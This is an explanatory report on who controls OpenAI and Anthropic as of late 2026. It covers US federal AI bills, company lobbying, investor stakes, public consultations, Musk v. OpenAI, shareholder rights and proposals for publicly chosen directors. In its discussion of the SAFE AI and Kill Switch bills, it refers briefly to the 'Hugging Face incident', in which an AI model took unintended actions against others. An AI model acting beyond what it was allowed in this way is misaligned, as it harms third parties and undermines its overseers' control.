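| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Bill | Yes | Independent organisations | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, because every advanced model needs approval | Independent organisations | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Government staff working inside the companies | Stronger state laws survive |
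| Anthropic's bill | Leaked discussion draft | Only if a court agrees | Evaluators who certify themselves | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft covered topics from AI literacy to cybersecurity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

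The July version would have let the government fine a company up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, much closer to the EU's fines than to California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, called it "a visibility bill at heart", backed by an emergency power. The July version would also have overridden parts of state law. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

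Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would openly require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, as the Trump administration already does informally. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have more freedom to decide case by case.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a full draft in early December. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against others, as happened to Hugging Face. The government could also limit how quickly a company's models improve and require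 people to oversee AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

Their main objection is that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, the evaluators would not have begun work until the middle of 2028.

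A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would let the government shut down or restrict a risky model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records so that investigators could learn what went wrong, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

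These proposals are unlikely to become law soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the bills get a hearing, but Trump could still veto them.

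### What the companies have lobbied for

Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

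*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, without ever letting the Commerce Department set safety standards. Hashim said this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, but considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

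After how the administration treated it that year, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge to rule before the government could block a release. But a court case might take weeks, and a dangerous model could be in use by then. The Center for American Progress suggests a better sequence, in which the government can impose a temporary restriction first but must disclose it and then defend it in court.

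The *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, notes that after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to propose adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. It adds that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

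Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went well beyond his company's draft bill a month after it leaked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

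David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis, since big companies can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers than new competitors can, and Anthropic has its own business to protect. However, a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most, because their rivals could use the time to catch up, and blocking risky training would affect Anthropic directly. Anthropic's leaked bill, which made its own models harder to stop, is much better evidence for Sacks's charge than Amodei's plan is.

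### Governments as shareholders

No government can choose either company's directors or their replacements. The attorneys general can ask a court to remove OpenAI Foundation directors who breach their duties. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar someone who has committed fraud from running it. In both cases, officials must prove the misconduct.

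Some foreign governments own shares in the two companies through state investment funds. Singapore's GIC jointly led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, helped lead it, and Singapore's Temasek and the Qatar Investment Authority took part. MGX also invested in OpenAI in 2024. The US government is not known to own shares in either company.

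These funds' votes give them little control, because outside investors can't normally choose directors at either company. Their influence comes from the money they might invest later. Amodei acknowledged this in a 2025 message to staff that Wired published, writing that Gulf investors could gain "soft power" through the implied promise of more investment.

Some proposals would give Americans a stake too. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to every adult. After ten years, the public would hold about 22% of each company if nobody sold. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a less specific proposal for a public fund that could invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI.

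Under the two companies' present rules, either plan would give people a share of the profits but almost no say over the models. A government that wanted a say would need a special share, like the ones held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust. The US government got one at U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The government paid nothing for this "golden share," which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

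## 2023 to December 2026: what the public has been asked and what it can do

No member of the public holds a special share in OpenAI or Anthropic. People who want to influence the companies can give their opinion when asked, go to court, buy stock where it is available, or vote for the officials who regulate AI.

### What the companies asked people

In May 2023 OpenAI's charity offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by 20 October. The grants covered only how models behave, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support, and not whether to release a model, who should sit on the board or how much investors should earn.

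OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people "ultimately decide on an outcome". But it said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding", so OpenAI did not have to adopt what the participants decided. It called the programme a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute for it.

OpenAI's grant program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the ten winning teams' results, which gave some reason to think people can agree. One team wrote guidelines with Americans on contentious subjects, including vaccines, and every guideline won more than 72% support across Democrats, Republicans and independents. On average, 85% of that team's participants backed a clause calling for regular updates to the policy.

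The teams had more trouble finding out what the public thinks. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so an online panel could overstate public optimism. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition tools worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages. Whoever runs a consultation can unintentionally affect the results through their choice of date, questions and recruitment method.

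OpenAI promised to set up a "Collective Alignment" team that would build public input into its models. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. It found that their views mostly agreed with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the passages that respondents disagreed with, but its own staff chose which ones.

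In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had helped to write. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, it invited about 1,000 American adults to contribute to a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge and revise its own answers. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's, to submit more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

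Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles. About half the ideas overlapped with the constitution its staff had already written, while the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories.

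This is good evidence that ordinary people can write workable rules for a model. In 2024 Anthropic added at least one of their ideas, a principle about disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But Anthropic did not commit to using the public's version, and its staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 nonprofit commission dealt with the charity's money, not with AI models. Its members included Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. The commission held forums across California to ask community leaders what OpenAI's charity should do, and gave nonbinding advice. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the commission recommended a $50 million fund for community groups, greater transparency, more contact with the people AI affects, and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable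 mission and its commercial interests. It then disbanded.

OpenAI created the fund but did much less to separate the Foundation from the business, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the business's board. The commission no longer existed, so it could not object. Ross had observed an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company, and he later called OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics "distressing".

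### Musk v. OpenAI

A court can give a company binding orders, but only in a case brought by someone with the right to sue. For charities, that person is usually the attorney general. Elon Musk tested whether anyone else could enforce a charity's purpose when he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He later added Microsoft as a defendant.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a copy of Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of 15 January 2026, sets out his claims. He argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open. He said its leaders had broken a charitable trust, defrauded him and unjustly enriched themselves by building a closed, profit-making business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

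Some of the evidence was embarrassing for OpenAI. A company witness confirmed that the charity had transferred "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, to the business. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from [Musk]" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which made it harder to believe that he had always insisted on a nonprofit.

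Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him.

#### Who may sue for a charity

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, first applied to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to become "relators", private people who bring a case on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused in April 2025. In a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), it said that the case would not serve the public interest and that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". The suspicion was fair, because Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for those assets two months earlier. When he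 asked the office to reconsider, it replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

Musk could still sue as a donor if the judge agreed that donors have that right. At first she was unsure about the merits. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But in her January 2026 order she ruled that he could take the claim to trial. She relied on three authorities:

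1. In *Holt* (1964), California's highest court let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, sue to enforce its purpose. The court saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power".
2. In a 2005 case, a California appeals court let a donor who had paid for a professorship at UCLA sue the university's foundation for ignoring the terms of the gift.
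3. The current *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the person who created a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. The previous edition excluded that person.

OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts in which the sponsor legally owns the money and the donor can only advise where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers thought accepting this argument would leave a great many charitable gifts without anyone to enforce their terms.

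Her ruling helps donors but not the general public. *Holt* was meant to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by outsiders, so a person who uses ChatGPT or fears what OpenAI might build has no special interest that would let them sue. Even a donor can sue only if they gave money for a specific purpose, since an ordinary gift to a charity's general funds does not create a trust. Whether Musk had attached such terms was a question for the trial.

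People outside the lawsuit could send the judge their arguments in "friend of the court" briefs, though a judge can ignore them. Delaware's attorney general and the advocacy group Encode filed such briefs on Musk's request to block the restructuring, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted both, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

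#### The verdict

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland on 28 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

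Musk had three years to sue, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He sued in August 2024, so he was probably too late if he knew, or should have known, before August 2021 what OpenAI was doing. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

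Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the profit cap or revealed how much the charity had transferred to the business. Still, the verdict is easy to understand given what Musk said in 2020.

Musk dismissed the verdict as a ruling on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Eight days later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on competition law. If the appeals court overturned the finding on timing, Musk would still have to prove that OpenAI breached a trust.

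The case therefore only partly settled who besides an attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose. A federal trial judge decided that a donor can do so in California, but other courts need not follow her. Philanthropy Roundtable, which represents donors, complains in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* that the verdict left donors' rights unsettled. It promotes a model state law that would let donors sue. Someone who gave money to OpenAI for a specific purpose might still be in time to challenge the October 2025 restructuring, but they would have to persuade a judge to disturb a deal that two attorneys general had accepted.

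Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but it forced the disclosure of Brockman's notes, the memo behind Altman's dismissal and the directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. No consultation has produced nearly as much information, but very few people could afford such a lawsuit.

### What a small Anthropic shareholder can do

Ten of Anthropic's Class A shares cost $830 at the offer price of $83 each. Their owner can vote, but the founders' company can outvote all Class A holders combined on general matters. The owner also has some rights that do not depend on winning a vote.

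Shareholders can sue if they think the directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit, but together they must own stock worth $2 million. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price, or 2,410 people with ten shares each. Delaware's statute uses the stock's value on the day they sue, so if the price had halved by then, they would need about 48,200 shares.

The plaintiffs must also have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision, so campaigners could not wait for Anthropic to release a dangerous model and then buy shares to sue over it. If the plaintiffs won, a judge could order the directors to act or to pay, but any money would normally go to the company.

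Under Delaware law, even a shareholder with one share can inspect minutes and other important board records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholder must describe that purpose in some detail, and the company can contest it in court. A shareholder could use this right to find out whether the board discussed a risky release, though the legal fees could easily exceed the value of their stock.

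Shareholders can also propose resolutions for the company's annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has allowed this for anyone who has owned $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. If that rule stays in place, someone who bought about 300 shares at the listing could submit a proposal from November 2027. Such resolutions are usually only advisory, so directors could ignore one that passed.

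Shareholders who lose money because a company misled them can sue under securities law without meeting the $2 million minimum. This gives Anthropic a reason to describe its risks honestly, but not necessarily to reduce them. Ordinary people have none of these rights at OpenAI unless they can obtain its shares, which are not yet on the stock market.

### Elections and ballot measures

California and Delaware both held elections for attorney general in November 2026. This gives voters in the two states some indirect influence over the only officials who can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's promises. Residents of the other 48 states and the many ChatGPT users abroad have no such influence. Even a Californian who cares about OpenAI also has to consider crime, housing and other issues when choosing an attorney general.

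Campaigners can press California's attorney general between elections. Coalitions of nonprofits did this before the 2025 settlement, and critics wrote to Bonta again in May 2026 to complain about the Foundation's board. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The campaign may have made him more willing to act, but the break-in was enough reason to sue, and the lawsuit would not produce the independent board the critics asked for.

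Californians can also make laws by popular vote. Sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures to put an ordinary law on the November 2026 ballot. A measure that passes binds companies like any other law, and the legislature generally cannot change it without voters' approval.

In late 2025, Californians filed proposals that would let the state review or reverse OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed competing measures on children's use of chatbots, and in January 2026 they agreed to combine them. By December 2026, none of these proposals had changed who controls OpenAI.

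A measure about control would probably face a court challenge, because the state where a corporation is registered normally governs its internal affairs, and OpenAI is registered in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers rejected a similar argument in Musk's case, pointing out that OpenAI had its headquarters in California and had built its charitable assets there. Money may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Sponsors often pay people to collect signatures, and an AI company can easily outspend a group of nonprofits, whether to defeat a measure or to propose a milder one.

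### Should the public have seats on the boards?

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government that would regulate them. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

They were much clearer about wanting rules. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Neither survey asked who should choose the companies' directors, and both came before the Hugging Face break-in and the Musk trial.

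OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate how AI behaves. One way to act on this would be to reserve board seats for people whom the public chooses. Directors can find out about a dangerous model before its release, while voters and legislators often hear about it afterwards. A public director could ask what the model might do to people who own no shares, and could vote against releasing it. Investors accept a similar arrangement in Germany, where employees fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies.

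Deciding who would choose these directors is harder. An American election would exclude most of humanity, whom both companies say they serve. A vote among users would exclude people who avoid the products, perhaps out of fear, and might attract little interest. Facebook let its users vote on policy changes from 2009 to 2012, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. About 670,000 of roughly a billion users took part in the last vote. Almost nine in ten voters opposed the proposed changes, which included ending the votes, but Facebook adopted them anyway.

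A randomly selected panel, like a jury, would avoid both campaign spending and low turnout. OpenAI listed this method among the possibilities for its 2023 grants. Panel members could hear from experts before choosing a director, but they would depend on whoever picked the experts. The director they chose would have the same legal duties as the rest of the board, and on a board of seven would need the votes of three other directors to block a decision.

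The case for leaving control to elected governments is that a law applies to every developer. If OpenAI's public directors made the company hold back a model, a competitor without such directors could release a similar one soon after. Governments can also impose fines and go to court, and citizens can vote them out.

However, governments can be slow and can misuse their power. The most ambitious draft bill in Congress would take 18 months to have most of its effects, and the Department of War tried to ruin much of Anthropic's business over a contract dispute. Public directors would be a useful addition for decisions that no law covers yet. But legislation is better for limits that must apply to everyone, such as a ban on releasing models that can help make biological weapons, because directors at one company can't bind another.

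The companies could try public directors without waiting for Congress. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, so it could offer one seat to someone nominated by a citizens' panel. Anthropic's trustees could do the same with one of their four seats, such as the one that had been empty since May. Those making the appointments would have to keep the right to reject unsuitable candidates, because the law holds them responsible for the choice. Neither has announced a plan to do this.
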